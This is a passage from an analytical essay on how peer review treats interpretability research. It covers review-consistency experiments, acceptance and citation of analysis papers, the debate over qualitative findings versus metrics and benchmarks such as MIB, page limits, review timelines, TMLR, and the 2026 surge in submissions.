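The organisers evidently doubt that reviewers follow the rules. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that call a paper unoriginal without giving references. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes software that checks reviews for ten of the 17 shortcuts on the current list, including complaints that results are not novel or do not beat the state of the art. NeurIPS similarly asks reviewers for its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets to point to the earlier work when they see a lack of novelty.

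Heavy workloads make it more tempting for reviewers to rely on benchmark scores, which they can check much faster than an argument about how a network works. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and says it faces a reviewing crisis, with submissions growing far faster than the number of people able to review them.

### Separating bias from noise

Many good papers are rejected through bad luck, so a researcher whose interpretability paper is rejected may be wrong to blame a bias against such work. NeurIPS measured how much chance affects its decisions in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees.

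If two committees each accepted papers at random with probability $p$, they would disagree whenever one accepted a paper and the other rejected it. The expected rate of disagreement is

$$2p(1-p)$$

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, so they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them if they had decided at random. The table compares this with the actual disagreement rate, using figures from Beygelzimer and colleagues.

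| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Rogers and Augenstein say that two committees disagreed on 57% of papers in 2014, which is a large overestimate. Even so, the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If two typical accepted papers were each sent to a new committee, both would be rejected about one time in four. Even a few rejections are therefore very weak evidence that reviewers dislike a kind of research.

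High benchmark scores do not protect a paper from this either. The main selling point of ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang probed, was its improved results on standard NLP tasks. Rogers and Augenstein recall that the ELMo paper got low ratings from ICLR reviewers and then won an award at NAACL, an NLP conference.

The experiments cannot show whether reviewers share a bias. If every reviewer took two points off any paper without a benchmark result, both committees would reject many of the same papers, and those decisions would count as consistent. If both committees rejected every interpretability paper, their decisions on those papers would be perfectly consistent.

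The same caution applies to Huang's estimate that paper quality accounts for 38% to 58% of the variance in ICLR ratings, depending on the year. "Quality" in this model means whatever leads different reviewers to give the same paper similar ratings. If reviewers all liked record benchmark scores, having one would count as part of a paper's quality.

If only some reviewers hold a preference, a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, returned to its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and traced the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments, to which they attributed about half of the variation. Reviewers' different tastes in novelty could be part of this. After the 2021 experiment, some area chairs described real disagreements about the value of a contribution, although 48% of the answers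 to a survey were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way.

A conference could test for a bias that reviewers share by sending some of them a paper with its benchmark results and others the same paper without them. The consistency experiments did not include such a test, so the best available evidence is how large numbers of analysis papers fare in review.

### How analysis papers have fared

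The new analysis track at ACL 2020 had a slightly higher acceptance rate than the conference as a whole, though the rates for individual tracks ranged from 17.9% to 41.7%. With only 95 papers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The figures therefore do not show that reviewers favoured analysis, but they make it unlikely that reviewers penalised it heavily.

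The following year's figures support the same conclusion. According to NAACL 2021's *Paper Review Process*, the same track accepted 28 of 110 papers, or 25.5%. Eight other tracks at that conference, including computational social science and information retrieval, together accepted 128 of 530, or 24.2%.

These rates may miss work that researchers sent elsewhere or never started because they expected a rejection. A dedicated track also tends to draw reviewers who care about the subject. Before 2020, analysis papers had to compete in ACL's other tracks, and the new track's figures don't measure how they did there. The figures also don't cover machine learning conferences, which were the ones Olah was criticizing.

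Still, the number of analysis papers grew quickly once the track existed. Mosbach and colleagues found that ACL and EMNLP published 90 in 2020 and 160 in 2023, an increase of 77.8%. No other track that had existed since 2020 grew as fast. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that NLP researchers cannot get credit for trying to understand models.

Machine learning conferences have accepted such work too. In 2023 ICLR accepted a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of attention heads. ICLR also accepted a study by Nanda and colleagues of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. They worked out how a small Transformer did addition that wraps around, like hours on a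 clock.

Neither study set a record on a standard benchmark, so both are counterexamples to the claim that a paper must do so to be accepted. They are weaker evidence against the complaint about novelty, because a reviewer could easily call either paper original. Wang and colleagues described one of the largest circuits reported in a language model at the time, and Nanda and colleagues proposed new ways to measure a network's progress during training. If ICLR had also accepted a careful follow-up that confirmed one of these circuits with existing methods, that would be stronger evidence.

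Researchers also get credit through citations after publication. Mosbach and colleagues paired analysis papers with papers from other tracks in the same year and calculated how often the analysis paper had more citations. In 2023, it had more than the machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than analysis in these citation comparisons that year. Most citations of analysis papers came from outside the subfield, though the researchers used an imperfect classifier to assign many of the citing papers to tracks.

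Analysis papers could be well cited even if review were biased against them. If reviewers held them to a higher standard, only the strongest would be accepted, and those would probably attract more citations than average. Citations show that other NLP researchers notice the analysis papers that get published, which weakens the broader claim that the field gives no credit for them.

It is less clear whether analysis leads to better models, as Olah hoped. Mosbach and colleagues looked at papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited analysis papers. Of those outside analysis, more than 33% proposed new methods, for example to reduce bias in models. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside analysis were not strongly influenced by any analysis paper, and the best-known datasets and models came largely from other work.

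They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, and 133 called analysis important. Most agreed that progress since 2019 would have been slower without it, but still possible. Among those who didn't work on analysis, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Several respondents objected to measuring the value of analysis by its effect on the rest of NLP, and one blamed the field's idea of usefulness on sociological factors in AI as a whole. These objections from within NLP are close to Olah's complaint.

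People chose whether to answer the survey, so those who like analysis may be overrepresented. The survey also provides little evidence on the part of Olah's complaint about careers. About 41% of the respondents were PhD students, and only five were full professors, who have much more influence over university hiring and promotion.

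## Qualitative findings and the demand for metrics

Researchers who try to understand a model still have to show that their explanations are right. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues observed that interpretability had no agreed way to do this. They compared it to fields that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm, where researchers do not yet agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results.

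### Three standards of evidence

Olah and colleagues described three standards that interpretability could adopt. People trained in deep learning often want a benchmark that measures how well an interpretability method works. People trained in human-computer interaction may prefer user studies, which test a method on its intended users. The third standard comes from natural science. A researcher studies the network as a biologist studies an organism, makes a factual claim about it and looks for evidence that would disprove the claim.

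They preferred the third because they wanted to know whether a statement about a network was true, while other evaluations mostly tested whether a method was useful. They thought researchers seldom worked this way because it is hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. A circuit is small enough to make such statements possible, and anyone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

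If the neuron does respond to windows above wheels, turning the grids of weights upside down should make it respond to wheels above windows. If it still responds most strongly to ordinary cars, that description is wrong. Olah and colleagues planned a test of this kind for a circuit that recognises dog heads, but left it to a later article.

They had more evidence about neurons that detect curves, for which they gave seven arguments. For example, when they rotated a photograph that activated one of these neurons, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle took over. Neurons in the next layer used the curve detectors to recognise circles and other curved shapes. None of this yields a score, and they admitted that the evidence could not rule out a rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons.

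However, a claim about a circuit covers very little of what a model does. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits. The retreat from full explanation at Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggests that this is much harder than they hoped. Falsifiability has lasted better as a standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) made it part of the definition of the field.

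### Careful measurement of the wrong thing

In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* criticized a pattern in some papers on interpretability and related machine learning. The researchers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure the metric very rigorously. Error bars show how precisely they measured the metric, but not whether it corresponds to the property. Olah and Jermyn called this "Cargo-Cult Science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward form of science.

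They named no examples apart from their own work, so it is hard to check how common the problem is. Raw probe accuracy would be a fair example from NLP analysis, since it can be high even for an untrained network, but NLP researchers found this problem themselves six years before the essay.

A single number also hides most of the data behind it. Olah and Jermyn illustrated this with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven points. In every set, the average $x$ is 9, the average $y$ is 7.5, and the correlation is about 0.82. On a graph, the first set is a loose upward trend, the second is a smooth arch, and the third is a straight line with one stray point. In the fourth, ten points share the same $x$, and the correlation comes entirely from the eleventh.

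This is less dangerous in a mature field, where researchers usually choose between a few well-understood theories and can pick a metric for which the theories predict different values. In a young field, the right theory may not have occurred to anyone. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn thought numbers were popular anyway because they are easy to defend. Presenting data in a familiar format is at worst dull science, which is reassuring when reviewers and employers reward benchmark scores.

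### The tanh penalty

Olah and Jermyn's own example came from sparse autoencoders. The penalty that keeps most features inactive is normally each feature's strength $f$ multiplied by a constant, which also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. In February 2024 Anthropic researchers reported trying a different penalty:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

Here $A$ sets how strongly the penalty pushes weak features towards zero, and $B$ sets how soon it levels off. If both are 1, a feature with a strength of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 0.1, as it would under the old penalty. A feature with a strength of 5 gets a penalty of about 1 instead of 5. Weakening it to 3 would barely reduce the penalty, so training puts little pressure on it to weaken.

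The standard metrics improved, often by a wide margin. For the same number of active features, the model did better when it ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many were active far too often, the worst of them on more than 10% of the text. The team could not fix this and dropped the penalty.

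Later work weakens this example. In June 2024 Anthropic researchers tested two newer kinds of autoencoder. Like the tanh autoencoders, these improved the standard metrics and had more features that were active unusually often. The researchers rated 100 features without knowing which autoencoder each came from. One scale from 1 to 5 measured how consistently a feature's passages fitted a pattern, and another measured how complex the pattern was. They found no discernible difference between the new autoencoders and the old kind. They concluded that the tanh autoencoders' features "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least when an autoencoder has a very large number of features and few are active at once. They inferred this from the newer autoencoders and reported no new test of the tanh penalty.

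Blind scoring cast doubt on the informal reading that had earlier cast doubt on the metrics. It still depends on a person's judgement of each feature, but it stops that person from favouring one method. Olah and Jermyn would probably welcome this, because they wanted metrics to grow out of qualitative work and to be treated sceptically at first. Their colleagues kept using metrics too. In an April 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team conceded that it had no gold-standard measure of an autoencoder's quality and called the training loss "a useful proxy". By August, Anthropic researchers had written a post on evaluating how interpretable features are.

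### The signal of structure

Without significance tests, researchers need another way to decide whether a qualitative finding is real. Olah and Jermyn proposed looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study rather than from noise, the instrument or some other source. The researcher does not have to understand the pattern yet.

Their main example is Robert Hooke, who drew cells under a microscope in the 1660s. A flawed lens can distort an image, but it cannot produce rows of tiny compartments. The cells would be just as real if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

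For neural networks, they pointed to the 5 by 5 grids of weights that connect earlier curve detectors to later ones. The weights are positive along the shape of the curve, and negative or close to zero around it. If the signs were random, with positive and negative equally likely, any particular arrangement would appear about once in $2^{25}$, or 33.6 million, grids. A single match might still be luck, because the researchers looked at many grids and would have been impressed by many arrangements. But luck cannot explain why the pattern appears in grid after grid and turns with the angle of the curve.

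This shows that something needs explaining, but not which explanation is correct. Olah and Jermyn also granted that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. The riskiest step is ruling out every other source of the pattern, because researchers may not think of the actual source.

### Striking pictures from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random weights to check saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an image network's output. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and made new maps at each step. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

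Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Some of their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their maps changed.

A third group of methods produced maps that were misleading to look at. These methods multiply each pixel by a measure of its influence, or do something close to that, so the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. But many of the map's values had changed sign. When the researchers took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Here a simple statistic revealed a failure that people could easily have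 missed by looking at the maps.

Olah and Jermyn discuss this problem and do not count such maps as a signal of structure, because the pattern may come from the photograph. Their test therefore gives the right answer here, but it helps that Adebayo and colleagues had already published the explanation. Researchers who compare against the random network do not have to guess where a pattern came from.

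The weights between curve detectors would pass the check, since random weights would destroy the pattern. Olah and Jermyn's other example, DeepDream, is harder to judge. DeepDream changes an image to make a network respond more strongly, often filling it with eyes and dogs. Nothing in a random network specifies a dog, so the dogs should disappear. Some of the swirling texture might remain, because a network's design affects what it computes even before training.

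Lists of passages that activate a feature are less reliable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, they gave a language model a description written from such a list and tested whether it could judge if the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature.

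The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. They were close to chance only when the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. Text has its own structure, and a feature that responds to a single word will produce a coherent list of passages even in a random network, so both the list and its score can look convincing when the model has learned nothing.

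Heap and colleagues found a better sign of learning. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they tended to respond to only one or a few. The researchers based this measurement on their informal observation that many features respond to a single word, which is how Olah and Jermyn think metrics should develop.

### Casper's case for benchmarks

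Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT who worked on AI safety, argued for more benchmarks a year before Olah and Jermyn's essay. In February 2023 Casper began a series of twelve forum posts with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Casper complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers picked their best examples, studied toy problems, relied on a lot of expert labour and had produced few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper wanted benchmarks that test whether a tool helps someone predict what a model will do on new inputs, control the model, or replace it with something simpler. Such benchmarks would give researchers concrete goals and show which methods work.

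Casper and Olah disagreed partly about the purpose of the research. Casper judged an interpretation by how useful it was, whereas *Zoom In* had asked whether it was true. They also saw different risks in picking examples. A few striking grids of weights can prove that a network contains understandable circuits, as Olah and Jermyn argued, but they do not show how much of the network is understandable. Casper was concerned with safety, where a tool must work on average or in the worst case, and a method that researchers judge by its best results may not.

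User studies gave Casper some support. Olah's group had popularised synthetic images that show what a neuron responds to most strongly. Casper cited a 2020 experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary photographs than from such synthetic images.

Casper had also helped build a benchmark for interpretability tools, discussed in an interview that May (Filan, 2023). The researchers planted "trojans" in an image network by training it to make a particular mistake whenever a chosen trigger appeared, so they knew which trigger caused each mistake. They then gave people the output of an interpretability tool and asked them to pick the trigger from a list. They tested nine tools on twelve trojans, and even the better tools led people to the right answer less than half the time on average.

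Casper complained that exploratory work made up most of the field, but did not want such work to end, and praised the studies of curve circuits and grokking for their thoroughness. Casper later contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has a section on using benchmarks to validate methods.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In April 2025 Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They acknowledged that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". MIB tests whether a method can locate a circuit and whether it can find where a model stores a particular piece of information.

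To score a circuit, they patch everything outside it with activations from a different input. They then measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the answer that the other input calls for:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{empty circuit}}{\text{full model} - \text{empty circuit}}$$

If the full model prefers the right answer by 4 points, an empty circuit by −2 and the circuit being tested by 2.5, the tested circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 75%. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and combines the results into two scores. One is higher when the circuits do the task well. The other measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match.

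The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a public competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report ten methods from four teams. On the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, random circuits in GPT-2 had a distance of 0.75 from the full model. The best existing methods had already reduced this to 0.03, and the best entries reduced it to 0.02. Teams improved their results by averaging several methods, or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between data samples.

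No entry won overall, because the ranking depended on which score was used. When Meta's Llama 3.1 answered multiple-choice questions, the entry that discarded unstable connections beat a leading existing method at finding circuits that do the task well, by 1.22 to 1.05. But its circuits were much further from the full model, at a distance of 0.45 against 0.14. The better method therefore depends on whether the goal is a circuit that performs well or an explanation of what the model does.

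The second part of the benchmark uses the interchange interventions that Geiger developed. For example, a method might identify part of an activation as storing a city's continent. The researcher copies that part from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If the identification is correct, the model should now place Paris in Asia. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the expected effect in Llama 3.1, averaged over layers.

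| What the researcher swaps | City's continent (%) | Carried digit in addition (%) | Multiple-choice answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53 | 35 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 47 | 86 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 38 | 80 |
| Directions trained for the purpose | 75 | 54 | 94 |
| Competition entry, simpler non-linear method | 84 | 53 | not reported |
| Competition entry, more complex non-linear method | 83 | not reported | 95 |

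Sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse than neurons in all three columns. This is a useful result about a popular tool, and nobody could have established it by looking at a few impressive features. The trained directions have an advantage in this comparison because, like probes, they learn from labelled examples.

The low scores for the carried digit are harder to interpret. In Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, the trained directions scored 31%, barely better than the 29% for swapping the whole activation. Either the methods failed to find the carried digit, or the model adds numbers without storing one in that form. The benchmark cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it tests for variables chosen in advance.

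High scores can also mislead. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may be flexible enough to find information that the model does not store, and compare this to probes that memorise their task. They want further checks before anyone concludes that the winning entries found something the model uses. Olah and Jermyn described the same weakness, that a score may rise without the explanation getting better.

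The benchmark partly checks its circuit scores using a model into which researchers built a known circuit. Random guesses at that circuit scored 0.44, where higher is better, and five existing methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The lowest-scoring of the five did best on most of the ordinary tasks when the researchers scored circuits by performance. This reversal could be an accident, since there is only one such model, but it is a reason to test more models with known circuits before trusting the rankings.

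## Review time, page limits and exploratory work

In 2020 the introduction to the Circuits thread argued that conference papers were the wrong size for findings about circuits, and that the natural unit was a short paper on one circuit or a small family of features.

### One circuit per article

Distill tried a different format, a thread of nine articles published between March 2020 and April 2021. One covered neurons that detect curves, and another covered neurons that respond where fine detail meets coarse. Researchers could suggest articles in an open Slack channel. The thread's previous authors decided which to include, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. The editors compared the format to a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. They thought it might be terrible, and planned to try two threads before reconsidering.

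The series format avoided a lot of repetition. *Zoom In* argued once that individual neurons and weights deserve study, and the later articles could start with the neurons themselves. Conference papers have to stand alone, so nine of them would have had to make the same case to nine sets of reviewers, any of whom could have objected that one family of neurons in one model was too little for a paper.

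NLP already had a paper category for small findings. ACL 2020 took short papers of four pages as well as long ones of eight, although it accepted only 208 of 1,185 short papers (17.6%), compared with 571 of 2,244 long ones (25.4%). ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026 sets the same limits, and short papers still have their own volume in ACL's *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). The big machine learning conferences had no such category in 2020, so the complaint was a fairer criticism of them than of NLP.

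Organisers have since become more suspicious of small papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Authors must now treat their own simultaneous submissions as prior work, and must cite and discuss them in any submission on a related topic. If authors break the rule, the chairs may reject without review everything they submitted.

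The chairs were worried about people using generative AI to mass-produce papers. A researcher who had found three real circuits could still submit three papers, discussing the other two in each. But the researcher would have to show reviewers what each paper adds to the others, whereas the Circuits thread was designed for closely related articles.

### Reports too long for a conference

Some of the same researchers later had the opposite problem. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists short "Circuits Updates" for most months of 2024 and 2025, alongside much longer reports. One of the long reports, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces about ten separate behaviours, including planning rhymes, adding numbers and refusing harmful requests. A second report that month describes the method.

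ICLR allows nine pages of main text at submission and ten in the final version, while ACL allows eight and nine. A nine-page paper covering ten behaviours would have less than a page for each, even without an introduction. The team could have split the report into ten papers, but readers would then have had to work out for themselves what the behaviours have in common.

These limits apply only to the main text. ICML allows eight pages plus unlimited appendices, and ICLR has a similar rule and does not require reviewers to read the appendices. Authors can therefore include as much material as they like, but reviewers might not check what is in the appendices.

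This matters more for qualitative work than for a new training method, whose main result often fits in one table. Olah and colleagues supported their account of curve detectors with seven arguments, most of which need pictures. If they had moved four of those arguments to an appendix, a reviewer could have rejected the account without seeing most of the evidence.

### How long a decision takes

The submission deadline for ACL 2026 was 5 January. Authors received their reviews on 10 March and the decision on 4 April, 89 days after the deadline. The conference opened on 2 July, and the proceedings are dated the same month, so publication took about six months.

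ICLR was slower. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 listed a submission deadline of 24 September 2025 and a decision date of 25 January, 123 days later, though another ICLR page gives the decision date as 22 January. The conference was under way by 23 April, seven months after the submission deadline.

A researcher who finishes a paper the day after a deadline also has to wait for the next one. ICLR has one deadline a year, though authors can submit to other machine learning conferences in between. ACL Rolling Review has several a year, including January, March, May and October in 2026.

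If a paper is rejected and resubmitted after a month of revision, and the second round lasts as long as the first, the second decision would come 208 days after the original deadline at ACL's pace, or about seven months. At ICLR's pace it would take 276 days, or about nine months.

If a conference accepts 25% of papers and every round is independent, the share accepted after $n$ rounds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^n$$

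On these assumptions, 44% of papers would be accepted within two rounds, 58% within three and 68% within four.

Independence is unrealistic because the same paper comes back. The NeurIPS experiment of 2021 shows how much this matters. Its committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so two independent committees would between them have accepted 40%. In fact a committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the other had rejected. The two together therefore accepted

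$$0.227 + 0.773 \times 0.149 \approx 0.34$$

or 34%. Both committees saw the same version, however, and authors who revise a paper between rounds may do better than that.

The same reviewers may also assess a paper's revision. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* page promises "review continuity" to authors who submit a revision in a later cycle. That helps if the reviewer wanted one more experiment and the authors have run it, but not if the reviewer thinks a single circuit is too small a topic.

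If all reviewers shared a prejudice, the estimate that assumes independent rounds would be much too optimistic. For example, if half of all papers had a 50% chance in every round and the other half had none, the conference would still accept 25% in the first round, but only 37.5% after two. The total could never exceed 50%, however often authors resubmitted the rest.

In NLP, rejection from the main conference delays a paper less than these figures suggest. ACL automatically considers rejected papers for *Findings*, and authors may take their existing reviews to another conference that uses ACL Rolling Review. At EMNLP 2020, the main conference and *Findings* together accepted 37.9% of submissions. At that rate, two independent rounds of review would together accept 61% of papers.

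### The anonymity period

Authors can avoid most of this delay by posting a preprint, but for several years ACL restricted preprints to keep reviewers from finding out whose paper they were judging. From one month before the deadline until the decision, authors could not post a version of the paper with their names on it, update one that was already public or promote the work online.

With ACL 2026's dates, the anonymity period would have run for 120 days, from 5 December to 4 April. Authors who posted a preprint before it began could leave it up, so those who planned ahead lost little. Those who finished a week before the deadline had to either wait just over three months to post a preprint or miss the deadline. If the conference rejected the paper, the next submission brought another anonymity period.

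ACL's anonymity period was awkward for people used to posting results on a forum as soon as they had them. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it was one of the things that discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting to NLP venues. ACL's executive committee dropped it in 2024. Reviewing is still double-blind, but the 2026 call for papers confirms that there is no anonymity period.

The rule does not explain why these researchers avoided conferences in general. ICLR allows preprints, yet until mid-2023 they seldom submitted to machine learning conferences either. Faster review also would not have persuaded everyone. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people in AI safety argued against publishing because they feared that the findings would help others build more dangerous systems.

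### Old findings and new models

Review delays do more harm when the models under study keep changing. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (ACL 2022), Samuel Bowman made the related complaint that NLP researchers, often to counter hype, cited the failures of old models as if they also applied to the best current ones.

One of Bowman's examples was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested 16 published systems that answer questions about a paragraph. When they added a misleading sentence to each paragraph, the systems' average score fell from 75% to 36%. All 16 systems were older than BERT. Later systems did much better on the same test, but researchers kept citing the result as evidence of a weakness in language technology in general.

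Bowman thought such claims reduced researchers' credibility when they warned about existing harms, such as bias in software that screens job applications, and left people unprepared for the effects of much more capable systems. The second worry is typical of safety researchers, and Bowman later joined Anthropic.

Jia and Liang's experiment on the SQuAD dataset is poor evidence against slow review. They posted the paper in July 2017 and presented it that September, so the result was current when it came out. It became outdated as models improved, but people kept citing it. Faster review would not have prevented that, but stating the model and its year in every citation would have helped. Review delay makes the problem somewhat worse, since a paper that appears seven months after submission describes a model at least seven months old.

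One can reply to Bowman that nobody should assume a new model is free of an old model's weakness. That is a good reason to repeat the experiment on the new model, but it does not justify citing the old result as though someone had already repeated it.

Bowman's warning also applies to mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues' ICLR 2023 paper described a circuit in a small GPT-2 model from 2019, and the field's main benchmark still included GPT-2 in 2025. Small, old models are easier to analyze, but a circuit found in one is weak evidence about a much larger model released this year.

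### Workshops, blog posts and a journal without deadlines

Researchers who want quick review can send a paper to a workshop. For its 2027 workshops, ICLR suggests a submission deadline of 1 February and requires organisers to announce decisions and make accepted papers public by 26 February. Most workshop papers are short, and authors can usually expand them for a conference afterwards. But hiring committees give workshop papers less weight, so workshops do little to address Olah's complaint that careers depend on conference papers.

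ICLR also has a track for blog posts. In its *BlogTrack 2026*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo presented a post that visualises the geometry of activations inside language models. In 2020, a post like that would have had few outlets with academic standing apart from Distill.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions on a rolling basis, comes closest to answering the whole complaint. It opened in March 2022, as its editors Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) announced in *TMLR is now accepting submissions*. Reviewers must judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* tell them not to reject a paper because its method lacks novelty or its results fall short of the state of the art. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should generally assume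 that someone would. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* add that a contribution can be modest.

A careful study of one circuit should pass that test, as should a replication of somebody else's circuit that teaches readers something new. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) reports that the journal accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review in 2024, or 51% when counting withdrawn papers and those the editors rejected without review. Authors choose where to send their work, so these rates do not show how a typical conference submission would do.

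TMLR accepts papers of any length but warns that very long ones take longer to review. Since November 2025, it has also accepted papers as web pages with interactive figures, which were a large part of Distill's appeal. A report as long as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* would be eligible, but TMLR would need to find three reviewers willing to read it.

TMLR does less well on speed. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* give a target of about nine weeks (63 days). Cho and colleagues reported a median of 97 days in 2024 for papers of up to 12 pages, six days longer than in 2023. The table compares this with the conferences.

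| Where | Main text at submission | Days from submission to decision |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026, short paper | 4 pages | 89 |
| ACL 2026, long paper | 8 pages | 89 |
| ICLR 2026 | 9 pages | 123 |
| ICLR 2027 | 9 pages | 82 (planned) |
| ICLR 2027 workshops | depends on the workshop | 25 (planned) |
| TMLR, 2024 | up to 12 pages | 97 (median) |
| TMLR, 2024 | over 12 pages | 113 (median) |

TMLR was faster than NeurIPS 2024, which took 126 days, but slower than the ACL 2026 calendar. TMLR's advantage is that authors can submit when they are ready and the journal publishes each paper as soon as the final version is approved. ACL authors wait another three months for the conference.

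Some of the delay comes after the reviews are in. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) measured the time from the third review to the decision for 4,865 papers. The journal's guidelines imply about 35 days, but the median was 45, and 82.5% of papers took longer than 35. The papers that waited longest were rejected only slightly more often than the fastest group (30.5% against 26.9%), so the extra time seems to have had little to do with how difficult the decision was.

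These alternatives weaken the complaint about exploratory work, but more for 2022 onwards than for 2020. TMLR did not exist when the Circuits thread began. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, an older journal that takes long papers, took over 200 days to reach a first decision in 2021. Preprints and workshops were available throughout, but in 2020 researchers lacked a quick outlet that reviewed a small finding thoroughly and also counted towards a career.

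In explaining ICLR's 2027 submission policies, the organisers list four purposes of review: helping researchers find work worth their attention, pushing authors to improve their work, showing outsiders what they can trust, and helping institutions decide whom to hire and fund. A preprint gets a finding to specialists on the first day, but a student applying for jobs still has to wait for the review.

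### The surge of 2026

All of these venues now receive far more papers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 10,518 submissions in January and 17,087 in May, a 62% increase. The number of reviewers grew by only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636, and the number of area chairs barely changed. If every paper needs three reviews, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer.

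Machine learning conferences had the same problem. *Record-Breaking Submissions*, a forum post by root, puts ICLR 2026 at 19,797 submissions, 70% more than the year before. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica's post on a statistics blog, describes an even larger increase at the journal TMLR, which used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19.

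A conference cannot let a queue of papers build up, because the meeting has a fixed date. ICLR shortened its timetable for 2027, setting a submission deadline of 25 September 2026 and promising decisions by 16 December. This cut the total time from 123 days to 82. The review period fell from 48 days to 41, the discussion with authors from 22 to 13, and the time from the end of that discussion to the decision from 53 to 28.

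Authors will hear back sooner but have less time to respond. Reviewers of work on a single model often ask whether a circuit also exists in a second model, and 13 days may be too short to find out. The faster timetable could therefore make it harder for such papers to recover from a doubtful first review.

A journal without deadlines can build up a queue. At the end of 2024 TMLR had 2,026 reviewers, each with a default quota of six papers a year. With three reviewers per paper, they could handle about 4,050 papers a year:

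$$\frac{2{,}026 \times 6}{3} = 4{,}052$$

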